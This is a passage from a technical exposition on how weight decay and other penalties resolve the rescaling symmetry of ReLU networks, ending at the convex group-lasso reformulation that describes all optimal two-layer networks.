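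For a network with exactly as many neurons as the true function needs, Rügamer concludes that, as the data grow, the posterior collapses onto the setting with the smallest weights and the reorderings of its neurons. This holds for the minimiser of the penalised loss, but it seems too strong for a posterior with a fixed prior. All points on an orbit fit the data equally well, so only the prior limits the spread along it, and more data do not narrow the prior. In the one-neuron example with a standard normal prior on both weights, even unlimited data at x = 1 would leave about a third of the probability outside the range from w = 0.65 to w = 1.5. Weight decay makes one point on the orbit the most probable without ruling out the points around it. However, Rügamer reports that the variance within a single ordering of the neurons vanished in sampling experiments, which is hard to reconcile with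 this calculation.

A network with more neurons than it needs has another source of uncertainty, which even the penalty does not affect. Several neurons can replace one without changing the function or the sum of squared weights. This works if each new neuron has the original neuron's weights multiplied by the square root of its share, where the shares c_1, …, c_k are non-negative and add up to 1. Rügamer shows that these shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution within the posterior, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameter (d + 1)/2 for d inputs.

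To check this, Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons and sampled the weights of networks with up to 40 neurons. The shares closely followed the predicted distribution. The sampler moved among different shares but rarely changed the order of the neurons, with fewer than one change expected per run.

This leftover uncertainty can mislead methods that work directly with weights. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, trains a network on a second task while protecting the weights that seemed important for the first. In Rügamer's experiment, the network had 20 neurons where five would have sufficed, and the redundancy inflated the importance estimates about sevenfold. Correcting for it reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125. Convergence checks for samplers can also fail, because separate runs may settle on different weights while their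 predictions already agree.

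## How weight decay picks one scaling for each neuron

Rescaling a neuron leaves the training loss unchanged, but it changes the sum of squared weights. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, rescaling by c > 0 makes its share of the penalty

(β/2)·(c²‖w‖² + v²/c²).

The first term grows without limit as c grows, and the second grows without limit as c approaches zero, so the total has a minimum at some positive value of c.

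### The balanced point on an orbit

Suppose that neither w nor v is zero. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product, and that the two are equal only if the numbers are. Here the numbers are c²‖w‖² and v²/c². Their product is ‖w‖²v² for every c, so

(β/2)·(c²‖w‖² + v²/c²) ≥ β|v|‖w‖.

The two sides are equal only if c²‖w‖² = v²/c², which means c² = |v|/‖w‖. Exactly one positive c satisfies this. At that scaling, the incoming and outgoing weights both have length √(|v|‖w‖), so the neuron is balanced.

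For example, the neuron 3·max(0, 2x − 1) has incoming weights (2, −1), whose length is √5, or about 2.24, and outgoing weight 3. Its sum of squared weights is 5 + 9 = 14. Rescaling by c = 1.158 balances the neuron, giving incoming weights (2.317, −1.158) and outgoing weight 2.590, and lowers the sum to 13.42. Rescaling by c = 4, as in the earlier example, raises it to 80.56.

The further a neuron is from balance, the faster the penalty rises. If its scaling factor is k times the balanced value, its penalty is (k² + 1/k²)/2 times the minimum. This ratio is about 1.02 for k = 1.1, 2.1 for k = 2, and 50 for k = 10.

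In a network with one hidden layer, the penalty is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term depends only on that neuron's own factor. The best factor for each neuron therefore doesn't depend on the others, and the m-dimensional orbit has a single point with the smallest penalty. An optimal network must lie at such a point, since rescaling an unbalanced neuron would lower the penalty without changing the loss. Deeper networks need a longer argument because neighbouring layers share weights.

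Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, call this result the neural balance theorem and describe the underlying fact as known, "albeit perhaps not widely". *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) traces it to Grandvalet's 1998 work. When a network has several outputs, each neuron has a vector of outgoing weights, whose length replaces |v|. Pal and Rai's procedure also moves a network to the balanced point when γ = ½.

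Many networks leave the biases out of the penalty. The proof in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) covers this case, with the bias also left out of ‖w‖. The penalty still picks one scaling for each neuron, slightly different from the one it picks when the bias is penalised. For the neuron 3·max(0, 2x − 1), c² is now 3/2, which gives an input weight and an outgoing weight of 2.449 each and a bias of −1.225.

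### Why any positive strength is enough

The condition c² = |v|/‖w‖ does not depend on the strength β. Usually β sets the trade-off between the loss and the penalty, but the loss is constant along an orbit, so the penalty alone determines the minimum there. Any positive β, however small, gives a minimum at the balanced point.

The weight decay strength β determines how much worse the other scalings are. The one-neuron networks with weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both compute max(0, x), but their sums of squared weights are 100.01 and 2. Their objectives differ by 4.9 at β = 0.1 and by only 0.00005 at β = 0.000001. In exact arithmetic, either gap breaks the tie.

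### Neurons with zero weights

If v = 0 and w is not zero, the formula for c has no positive solution. The neuron's penalty, (β/2)c²‖w‖², falls towards zero as c shrinks but never reaches it, so no scaling minimises it. An optimal network can't contain such a neuron, because the neuron adds nothing to the output and setting w to zero would remove the remaining penalty without changing the function. The same argument applies when w = 0 and v is not zero, because max(0, 0) = 0 and the neuron again adds nothing to the output.

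In an optimal network, w and v are therefore either both non-zero or both zero, and a neuron whose weights are all zero counts as balanced. Eshima and Yamada state this condition explicitly in their proof for one-dimensional inputs.

Weight decay also forces the weights of any neuron that is off at every training input to be zero. These weights could otherwise take many different values, but setting them to zero lowers the penalty without changing the training loss.

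### The cost of a balanced neuron

A balanced neuron adds β|v|‖w‖ to the objective. The product |v|‖w‖ is the same everywhere on an orbit, so it depends on the neuron's function and not on its scaling. It equals the steepest slope of the neuron's contribution if the neuron has no bias, and is an upper bound on that slope otherwise. Yang and colleagues conclude that weight decay favours networks whose individual neurons change their output slowly as the input changes.

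Minimising the regularised objective therefore amounts to minimising

training loss + β·Σ |v_i|‖w_i‖

and then balancing every neuron. Yang and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solutions up to this last step. The step is necessary because the product penalty, being constant along orbits, does not break the tie itself.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, derived another form of the same problem. Rescaling each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1 turns the penalty into β·Σ|v_i|, a sum of absolute values. They were trying to explain why test error kept falling as they widened networks well beyond the size needed to fit the training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, 32 hidden neurons were enough for a perfect fit, yet larger networks did better on new images. They suggested that small weights, more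 than a small number of neurons, keep such networks from overfitting. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) extends the equivalence to networks with unpenalised biases.

Weight decay can switch neurons off completely, even though its formula contains only squares, because the resulting penalty on a neuron's contribution is proportional to its absolute value. The slope of z² approaches zero as z does, so a squared penalty pushes a very small weight toward zero only weakly. The slope of |z| has magnitude 1 for any nonzero z, so the push on a neuron's contribution doesn't weaken as the contribution shrinks.

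### The one-neuron example with weight decay

With training input 1 and target 1, the regularised objective of the one-neuron network is

½(v·max(0, w) − 1)² + (β/2)(w² + v²).

The zero network, w = v = 0, has objective ½. Any other setting with w ≤ 0 or v ≤ 0 has a higher objective. Its output at x = 1 is at most 0, so its loss is at least ½, and its penalty is positive.

That leaves settings in which both weights are positive. Let p = wv be the output at x = 1. Among all settings with the same p, the balanced one, w = v = √p, has the smallest penalty, βp. The problem is now to minimise a function of one variable,

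½(p − 1)² + βp,

whose slope is p − 1 + β. If β is below 1, the slope is zero at p = 1 − β, so the only optimal solution is w = v = √(1 − β). Its objective is β − β²/2, which is lower than the zero network's by ½(1 − β)². If β is 1 or more, the slope is positive for every p > 0. The objective then rises as soon as the output leaves zero, and only the zero network is optimal.

| β | w = v | Output at x = 1 | Training loss | Objective |
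|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.00995 |
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weight decay makes the solution unique, but it also shrinks the network's output. At β = 0.1 the network computes 0.9·max(0, x), so every positive output is 10 per cent too small. The objective is 0.095, of which 0.005 is training loss and 0.09 is the penalty.

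Without weight decay, the Hessian's eigenvalue in the direction along the optimal curve was zero. With decay, the eigenvalues at the optimum are 2β and 2 − 2β, which are 0.2 and 1.8 at β = 0.1. Both are positive for β between 0 and 1, so the objective rises in every direction from the optimum, which removes the tie along the curve. For small β, the objective rises only slowly in that direction because the eigenvalue there is 2β.

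Weight decay acts differently on a model with a single weight. In Apte's example with a = c = 1, the weight ends at 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 1 and never reaches zero, however strong the penalty. The neuron's output does reach zero, at β = 1, because multiplying two penalised weights turns the squared penalty into one proportional to |p|.

### Shrinkage with more data

Eshima and Yamada's solution for a single input without bias extends this example to any number of data points. For the training inputs above zero, let b be the sum of x_j·y_j and S the sum of x_j². Without weight decay, a wide enough network has slope b/S for positive inputs. Weight decay moves b towards zero by β, stopping at zero, before the division by S. Statisticians call this shift soft thresholding. The single data point (1, 1) has b = S = 1, which gives the slope 1 − β found above.

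For the two points (1, 1) and (2, 2), b = S = 5. The slope is 1 − β/5, or 0.98 at β = 0.1, so the shrinkage is a fifth as large as with one point. Adding data reduces the penalty's effect here because the loss sums the squared error over the data. If the loss were an average, adding data would not necessarily have this effect.

The negative side has its own threshold. If we add the point x = −1 with target 0.5, that side has |b| = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the network outputs 0.4 at x = −1. For β between 0.5 and 5, the optimal network is zero for all negative inputs but still rises for positive ones. When β is 5 or more, it is zero everywhere.

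With more than one input, no comparably simple formula is available, but Eshima and Yamada's proof contains a condition for complete collapse. It applies to any loss that is a convex function of the network's outputs. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the n outputs, taken where all outputs are zero, and let ‖X‖ be the largest factor by which the matrix of training inputs can stretch a vector. If

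β > ‖g‖·‖X‖,

the zero network is the only optimal solution.

Because the loss is convex, moving the outputs a distance r away from zero lowers it by at most ‖g‖·r. A neuron can move the outputs by at most ‖X‖·|v|‖w‖, and its penalty is at least β|v|‖w‖. If β exceeds ‖g‖·‖X‖, every nonzero neuron therefore adds more to the penalty than it can take off the loss. For the squared error, ‖g‖ is the length of the vector of targets. In the three-point example, the condition guarantees collapse when β is above 5.61, which is slightly higher than the true threshold of 5.

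### The limit of very weak weight decay

As β approaches zero, the shrinkage disappears and the optimal solution of the one-neuron problem approaches w = v = 1, the point on the curve wv = 1 closest to the origin. At β = 0 itself, every point on the curve is optimal, so training with vanishingly small weight decay is a different problem from training with none.

Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, prove a general version for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a penalty on all weights and biases. If one optimal solution is chosen for each penalty strength in any sequence approaching zero, these solutions stay within a bounded region, and some subsequence of them converges. The limit is an optimal solution of the unregularised problem and has the smallest sum of squared weights of all such solutions.

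Their objective depends on the network's function over a whole connected region, not just at n data points. It must be coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the function and its slopes grow. It must also be weakly lower semicontinuous, which roughly means that its value can't jump upwards when a sequence of functions reaches its limit. One example is fitting both the values and the slopes of a target function throughout the region. The squared error on a finite data set is not coercive, because a function can become arbitrarily large between the data points without affecting it.

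The main step of the proof nevertheless carries over. Let L_0 be the lowest unregularised loss, θ* an optimal solution of the unregularised problem with the smallest norm, and θ_β an optimal solution at strength β. Since no setting has a loss below L_0, and θ_β does at least as well as θ* on the regularised objective,

L_0 + (β/2)‖θ_β‖² ≤ L(θ_β) + (β/2)‖θ_β‖² ≤ L_0 + (β/2)‖θ*‖².

Comparing the two ends of the inequalities shows that the norm of θ_β is at most that of θ*, so the solutions stay bounded. The inequalities also show that the loss of θ_β exceeds L_0 by at most (β/2)‖θ*‖², which goes to zero as β does. Any limit of these solutions as β goes to zero is therefore optimal without weight decay, and its norm is at most that of θ*.

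This reasoning applies whenever the loss varies continuously with the weights and the unregularised problem has an optimal solution. Both conditions hold for a network with one hidden layer and one output, trained with squared error.

The result guarantees convergence only for a subsequence because several unregularised solutions can share the smallest norm. Swapping two different neurons, for example, gives another solution with the same norm. A sequence of regularised solutions could alternate between the two orderings forever, with the subsequence for each ordering converging to a different limit.

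### When the unregularised problem has no solution

Weight decay also guarantees that an optimal solution exists for any continuous, non-negative loss. A set of weights can have a lower total of loss and penalty than the all-zero network only if its penalty is smaller than the all-zero network's loss. This restricts the search to a closed ball around the origin, and a continuous function always has a minimum on such a ball.

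Weight decay therefore gives cross-entropy a minimum, which it often lacks otherwise. For the one-neuron network and a single example x = 1 with label 1, the objective at a balanced setting is log(1 + e^(−p)) + βp. If β is below ½, its only minimum is at p = log(1/β − 1). This gives an output of 2.20 at β = 0.1, 4.60 at β = 0.01 and 6.91 at β = 0.001. Each weight decay strength has one optimal solution, but the solutions go to infinity as β approaches zero, so the bound from the previous argument fails.

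The direction of the weights can still settle as weight decay vanishes. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies this limit for the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy). For a network with one hidden layer, the normalised margin is the smallest value of y_j·f(x_j) in the training data, divided by the sum of squared weights. It measures how clearly the network classifies its hardest example relative to the size of its weights. The paper proves that the normalised margin of the regularised solutions approaches the largest value that any network of the same architecture can have. In the one-neuron example, the normalised margin is wv/(w² + v²), which is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when w = v. The limit therefore still selects balanced weights but no longer fixes their size.

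Keeping the weights finite can make the fit worse. *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* describes an experiment on a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a fixed pattern of missing connections. The task was to return the inputs in reverse order. A network with this pattern can approximate that ever more closely only if its weights keep growing. Weight decay stopped the weights from diverging, but the training loss was higher than without it.

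### One solution per orbit

For every β > 0, each rescaling orbit of a network with one hidden layer contains at most one optimal solution. Rügamer combines this with a theorem about which networks compute the same function. If an optimal network's function needs all m neurons, and no two of their incoming weight vectors lie on the same line through the origin, then every other optimal network that computes this function has the same neurons in a different order.

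The regularised problem can still have infinitely many optimal networks, because optimal solutions can lie on different orbits. If we add a second neuron to the example with one data point, every network with w_1 = v_1 ≥ 0, w_2 = v_2 ≥ 0 and w_1² + w_2² = 1 − β is optimal. These networks form a quarter of a circle. They are all balanced, but no two lie on the same orbit.

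## Which penalties remove the tie and which do not

Weight decay fixes a neuron's scaling because its penalty rises in both directions along the rescaling orbit away from the balanced point. Some other common penalties leave the tie in place, and others leave the training problem without an optimal solution.

### A general test

Take a neuron whose incoming weights w and outgoing weight v are both non-zero, and let r(c) be its penalty after we multiply w by c > 0 and divide v by c. This rescaling doesn't change the training loss, so a continuous penalty determines the scaling if, for every such w and v, r(c) grows without bound as c approaches zero and as c goes to infinity, and has exactly one minimum in between.

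Writing c = e^t makes the second condition easier to check. Under weight decay, the penalty becomes

(β/2)·(e^(2t)‖w‖² + e^(−2t)v²),

which is a strictly convex function of t and so has at most one minimiser. The growth in both directions guarantees that it has one.

A convex penalty may fail to remove the tie if it does not eventually grow in both directions. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021), which studies rescaling in recurrent networks, gives the example of e^t, which is convex but keeps falling as t decreases, so it never reaches a minimum.

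Growth is not enough without a single minimum either. Suppose the penalty is β times the largest absolute weight in a network with one input, no biases and two neurons, whose products |v_i|·|w_i| are 1 and 4. The neuron with product 4 must have a weight of at least 2, so the penalty is at least 2β. If both of its weights have size 2, the other neuron's input weight can have any size from ½ to 2 without raising the penalty.

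### Different strengths for the two layers

Suppose weight decay has strength β₁ on the incoming weights and β₂ on the outgoing weight, both positive. By the same inequality as before,

½·(β₁c²‖w‖² + β₂v²/c²) ≥ √(β₁β₂)·|v|‖w‖,

and the two sides are equal only when the two terms on the left are. The optimal weights therefore satisfy β₁‖w‖² = β₂v², so the layer with the stronger penalty has the smaller weights.

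The right-hand side depends on the strengths only through their product β₁β₂, so only their geometric mean affects the trade-off with the training loss. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.025 therefore lead to the same optimal functions as a single strength of 0.1. Unequal strengths do change which point on the orbit is best, and in this example the outgoing weight is four times as long as the incoming weights.

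### L1 and other powers

An L1 penalty adds up absolute values instead of squares. With ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, a neuron's penalty is

β·(c‖w‖₁ + |v|/c) ≥ 2β·√(|v|‖w‖₁).

Equality holds only at c² = |v|/‖w‖₁, so L1 also selects one scaling, and ‖w‖₁ = |v| after rescaling. At that scaling, the L1 penalty is proportional to the square root of the product of the norms, whereas weight decay gives a penalty proportional to the product itself.

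The square root in the L1 penalty makes the penalty large relative to the output for small neurons. For the one-neuron network with training input 1 and target 1, training minimises ½(p − 1)² + 2β√p over the output p. Close to zero, √p rises much faster than the loss falls, so the zero network is a local minimum for every β > 0, and gradient descent that starts near enough to it will end there. As β increases, the optimal output shrinks to ⅔ and then jumps to zero at β ≈ 0.272. At that value, the zero network and the network with output ⅔ are equally good, so two different functions tie even though L1 has removed the tie between scalings.

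The same calculation works for a penalty on the p-th powers of the weights for any p > 0, including p below 1, which favours networks with few active neurons. In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) prove that the sum of these powers has exactly one minimum over all rescalings of a ReLU network of any depth, provided that every hidden neuron is connected to at least one input neuron and one output neuron. Stock, Harvey and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of this kind on the connections between hidden neurons, every local minimum of the regularised loss is balanced, meaning that each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections have the same total penalty. Otherwise a small rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the unregularised loss.

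### A penalty on one layer only

A penalty on only the incoming weights becomes (β/2)·c²‖w‖² when we multiply those weights by c and divide the outgoing weight by c. Shrinking c makes the penalty as small as we like without changing the network's output. The penalty reaches zero only if w = 0, and then the neuron contributes nothing.

In the one-neuron example with β = 0.1, the objective is 0.0005 at w = 0.1, v = 10 and 0.000005 at w = 0.01, v = 100. It jumps to ½ at w = 0, so no setting attains the greatest lower bound of zero.

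In general, if the unregularised problem has an optimal solution, the regularised objective can get arbitrarily close to the lowest unregularised loss for any β. It attains that value, and so has an optimal solution, only if a network that outputs zero on all the training data is already optimal for the unregularised problem. Penalising only the outgoing weights causes the same problem, but with c going to infinity. A one-layer penalty therefore does not restrain the learned function.

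Even a very weak penalty on the other layer restores the optimum. For example, with β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.00001, the effective strength is √(β₁β₂) = 0.001, and the magnitude of the outgoing weight is 100 times the norm of the incoming weights.

### The path norm

The path norm multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and takes a norm of these products. Rescaling preserves the products, so r(c) is constant and the path norm does not remove the tie at all.

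Several versions of the path norm are in use. A neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 has path products 6 and 8. Their absolute values sum to 14, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 10, which equals |v|‖w‖. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, note that some authors use the sum of |v_i|‖w_i‖ over the neurons, while their version for p = 1 uses ‖w_i‖₁. The choice affects which functions are optimal, but none of these versions fixes the scaling. The sum of |v_i|‖w_i‖ gives the same optimal functions as weight decay. In Nakhleh and Nowak's construction of optimal networks, each neuron's scale can be any positive number.

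Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, wanted this invariance because ordinary gradient descent lacks it. Suppose the one-neuron network outputs 1 at x = 1 but the target is 2. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 from w = v = 1 gives w = v = 1.1 and an output of 1.21. A step with the same learning rate from w = 10, v = 0.1, which computes the same function, gives w = 10.01, v = 1.1 and an output of about 11.

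Path-SGD divides each weight's gradient by a number computed from the other weights on its paths. In this example, it divides the gradient for w by v² and the gradient for v by w². The second network then moves to w = 11, v = 0.11, and both networks output 1.21. The paper proves that networks on the same orbit stay on the same orbit after every Path-SGD step.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested Path-SGD by training networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four image data sets, starting from both ordinary and strongly rescaled weights. The rescaling badly hurt SGD and AdaGrad, another standard optimiser, but did not affect Path-SGD. Path-SGD also often learned faster from ordinary weights, although SGD had a slightly lower test error on CIFAR-100 without dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

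The path norm is also related to max-norm regularisation, which limits the largest norm of the incoming weights of any unit, including the output unit. Unlike the path norm, this largest norm changes under rescaling. Neyshabur and colleagues show that its smallest value on an orbit, raised to the power of the number of weight layers, equals the path norm. For two hidden neurons with |v_i|‖w_i‖ equal to 3 and 4, the squared version of the path norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the smallest possible max-norm is √5. Only one scaling achieves this minimum, with ‖w_i‖ = √5 for both neurons.

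Vidal and colleagues give a different argument for penalties like the path norm. They survey a theorem that, for sufficiently large networks, guarantees that certain local minima are global if the network and the penalty are positively homogeneous of the same degree. Weight decay has degree 2, which matches a network with one hidden layer but not a deeper one. They conclude that weight decay is unsuitable for deep networks, whereas Path-SGD fits the theory. However, a penalty helps remove the rescaling tie when it varies along an orbit while the function stays the same.

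### Fixing the length of the incoming weights

Requiring ‖w_i‖ = 1 removes the freedom to rescale, even with no penalty, because exactly one c > 0 gives c·w_i length 1. The requirement doesn't restrict the functions a network can compute, since the outgoing weight can be multiplied by the original length to compensate.

A limit of ‖w_i‖ ≤ 1 does not fix the scaling by itself, because w_i can still be shorter. Adding a penalty on |v_i| fixes it, because lengthening w_i to the limit allows a smaller outgoing weight v_i. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used this combination in their reformulation of weight decay.

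The constraint leaves a tie that weight decay removes. If v_i = 0, the neuron contributes nothing, so w_i can point in any direction. Weight decay would set w_i to zero, but the constraint rules that out. If an optimal network has an unused neuron and more than one input (counting the constant input for the bias), it is therefore still one of infinitely many optimal networks.

The table gives the optimal weights of the one-neuron network with training input 1 and target 1.

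| Penalty or constraint | w | v | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, β = 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay, β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.025 | 0.474 | 1.897 | 0.9 |
| L1 on both weights, β = 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.894 |
| Path norm, β = 0.1 | any positive number | 0.9/w | 0.9 |
| L2 on one weight only | no optimum | no optimum | no optimum |
| Length of w fixed at 1, penalty 0.1·\|v\| | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
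| Length of w fixed at 1, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that a constraint can fix the scaling without shrinking the output.

Another option is to rescale the network during training. Stock, Graham and colleagues do this after every gradient step, moving the network towards the point on its orbit with the smallest weights. Lebeurrier and colleagues instead choose the scaling based on its effect on training speed. On CIFAR-10, rescaling only the initial weights let them match the baseline's accuracy in two-thirds as many epochs (passes over the data).

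### Biases without a penalty

If weight decay leaves out the biases, no rescaling minimises the penalty on a neuron with zero input weights, a positive bias b and a nonzero output weight v. The neuron adds the constant v·b to the output, and its penalty after rescaling by c is (β/2)·v²/c², which falls towards zero as c grows but never reaches it.

For example, suppose that every target is 1 and the network has no separate output bias. A neuron with zero input weights, bias b and outgoing weight 1/b fits the data perfectly, with a penalty of β/(2b²). Increasing b from 1 to 10 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100, and no value of b is best because a larger one always reduces the penalty further. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* uses this construction to explain why leaving out the output bias doesn't change its results, which concern the greatest lower bound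 of the penalty and not whether a network attains it.

An unpenalised output bias can supply the constant, so an optimal network no longer needs a neuron to do so. But a smaller tie can remain. If an unused neuron has zero input and outgoing weights, its bias affects neither the output nor the penalty and can take any value.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises each neuron's weighted sum over a batch of training examples before applying ReLU. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of w·x over the batch, the neuron contributes

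v·max(0, γ·(w·x − μ)/s + δ),

where γ and δ are trainable numbers. Multiplying w by c > 0 multiplies w·x, μ and s by c, and the factors cancel. The output therefore ignores the length of w, and no other weight has to compensate.

Scaling w by c changes an L2 penalty on w alone to (β/2)·c²‖w‖², which falls towards zero as c shrinks. The penalty can't reach zero because the standardised sum is undefined at w = 0, so the regularised problem has no minimiser. Van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the penalty has no influence on which functions are best.

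The usual rescaling freedom now applies to the other parameters, since multiplying γ and δ by c and dividing v by c preserves the output. Penalising all three fixes this scaling at γ² + δ² = v². *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2021) penalises w as well, and shows that the problem is equivalent to minimising the loss plus β·Σ|v_i| with γ_i² + δ_i² = 1. The penalty on w disappears from this equivalent problem. The equivalence concerns the lowest value that the original objective can approach, because shrinking w always lowers that objective a little further.

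Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. The output then depends slightly on the length of w, and the loss with a penalty on all the parameters has a minimum again. If γ has no penalty, it can grow to compensate for a shrinking w, and there is again no minimum. Software libraries and practitioners differ in whether they penalise γ, according to *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022).

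Weight decay on w still affects training, because the length of w controls how fast its direction changes. Doubling the length halves the gradient, and a step of a given size turns a vector twice as long half as far, so the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate. Without weight decay, gradient steps tend to lengthen w, which slows learning. With weight decay of strength λ, van Laarhoven estimates that the length settles at around the fourth root of η/λ. The effective rate is then proportional to √(ηλ), so halving the learning rate and doubling the weight decay should roughly cancel out.

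Experiments on CIFAR-10 supported this estimate. Test error stayed roughly constant along lines of equal effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference, except at large values.

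## The convex problem that describes all optimal networks

Weight decay leaves at most one optimal network on each rescaling orbit, so any remaining ties are between networks on different orbits. The regularised objective is still not convex in the weights, which can make these ties hard to find, but *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives a convex problem with the same minimum value. For a wide enough network with one hidden layer, the solutions of this problem give every optimal network, and we can use linear algebra to check whether there is more than one.

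### One vector for each neuron

Training with weight decay amounts to minimising the training loss plus β·Σ|v_i|‖w_i‖ and then balancing every neuron. Rescaling changes neither term, so a neuron matters only through the sign of v_i and the vector

u_i = |v_i|·w_i.

By positive homogeneity, the neuron contributes max(0, u_i·x) if v_i is positive and −max(0, u_i·x) if v_i is negative. Its penalty is β‖u_i‖.

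All rescalings of a neuron have the same u_i. The one-neuron solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2), whose average was not optimal, both become u = 1. The problem no longer contains products of weights, and the penalty is a convex function of u_i.

The ReLU still makes the loss non-convex. For a single training example with x = 1 and target 1, the loss ½(max(0, u) − 1)² is ½ at u = −1 and 0 at u = 1. A convex function would be at most ¼ at the midpoint, u = 0, but this loss is ½ there.

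### Activation patterns

This failure comes from the point where the neuron switches on. While a neuron's activation pattern stays the same, its output at each training input x_j is linear in u, equal to u·x_j if the neuron is on at x_j and 0 if it is off.

The vectors u with a given pattern satisfy u·x_j ≥ 0 for the inputs that are on and u·x_j ≤ 0 for those that are off. They form a convex cone, which means adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another vector with the same pattern. Neighbouring cones share their boundaries, where u·x_j = 0 for some input.

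There are at most 2^n patterns, one for each subset of the n training inputs, and often far fewer. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an example with the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where only six of the eight subsets are possible. The third input is the sum of the other two, so no neuron can be on for the third alone, or on for the first two and off for the third.

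Each pattern needs at most two vectors, one for neurons with positive outgoing weights and one for neurons with negative ones. If two neurons have the same pattern and the same sign, a single neuron with the sum of their vectors gives the same outputs on the training data. The length of the sum is at most the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality), so the penalty does not rise. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) uses the same fact to explain why listing a pattern more than once makes little difference.

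For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on for all three of the inputs above. Their combined outputs are 1, 1 and 2, and the single vector (1, 1) gives the same outputs. Replacing the pair with this vector reduces the total length from 2 to 1.41. Merging two vectors this way always reduces the total length unless they point in the same direction, so neurons with the same pattern and sign must point in the same direction in an optimal network.

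### The convex problem

Let C_k be the cone for pattern k, with k running from 1 to K. Each pattern gets a vector p_k for positive outgoing weights and a vector q_k for negative ones. The convex problem is to minimise

loss(f_1, …, f_n) + β·Σ (‖p_k‖ + ‖q_k‖), with p_k and q_k in C_k.

Here f_j, the output at training input x_j, is the sum of (p_k − q_k)·x_j over all patterns k that are on at x_j.

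The problem is convex. Its outputs are linear in the unknown vectors, the loss is convex in the outputs, and lengths are convex functions. The cones are also convex sets. Statisticians call a problem with this kind of penalty a group lasso. Each vector that the penalty sets to zero removes one neuron from the network.

Each vector must stay in its cone because a vector outside C_k would produce outputs that no ReLU neuron with that vector can produce. However, Eshima and Yamada prove that this restriction can be dropped when there is a single input and no bias. Each cone is then a half-line, and a number p_k on the wrong side of zero can be replaced by q_k = −p_k, which has the same effect and the same length. With more inputs, a vector can lie outside both C_k and its mirror image, so this replacement is not always possible.

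### From the convex solution back to a network

Each non-zero vector becomes one balanced neuron:

- p_k gives incoming weights p_k/√‖p_k‖ and outgoing weight √‖p_k‖.
- q_k gives incoming weights q_k/√‖q_k‖ and outgoing weight −√‖q_k‖.

The incoming and outgoing weights of the first neuron both have length √‖p_k‖, so their weight decay penalty is (β/2)·2‖p_k‖ = β‖p_k‖, the same as in the convex problem.

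In the three-input example, Wang and colleagues set the targets to 1, 0 and 0 and β to 0.1. Only one of the twelve vectors in the convex problem is non-zero at the optimum, with a value of about (0.86, −0.79). It belongs to the pattern that is on for the first and third inputs. The corresponding neuron has incoming weights of about (0.795, −0.732) and an outgoing weight of 1.080, which give outputs of about 0.86, 0 and 0.07 on the three inputs.

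Let m* be the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution of the convex problem. If the network has m ≥ m* neurons, the two problems have the same lowest value. Adding up any network's vectors u_i for each pattern and sign gives a candidate for the convex problem whose objective is no higher than the network's. Conversely, an optimal convex solution with m* non-zero vectors gives a network with the same objective, using one neuron for each of those vectors. Kim and colleagues state that m* is at most n, so a network with as many neurons as training examples is always wide enough.

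A narrower network's lowest objective can be higher than that of the convex problem. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and −1, both targets are 1, there is no bias, and β = 0.1. A single neuron can be active at only one of the two inputs, so its lowest objective is 0.095 for the input it fits plus ½ for the other, or 0.595. Two neurons achieve 0.19, which is also the lowest value of the convex problem, so m* = 2.

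Pilanci and Ergen showed how to build one optimal network from a convex solution. Wang and colleagues proved that for m ≥ m*, the convex solutions with at most m non-zero vectors give all optimal networks, up to permutation and splitting. Splitting replaces a neuron with several copies whose vectors u_i add up to the original neuron's vector. This happens in the earlier quarter circle of two-neuron networks, which all correspond to the single convex solution p = 1 − β.

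### Why the model fit is unique

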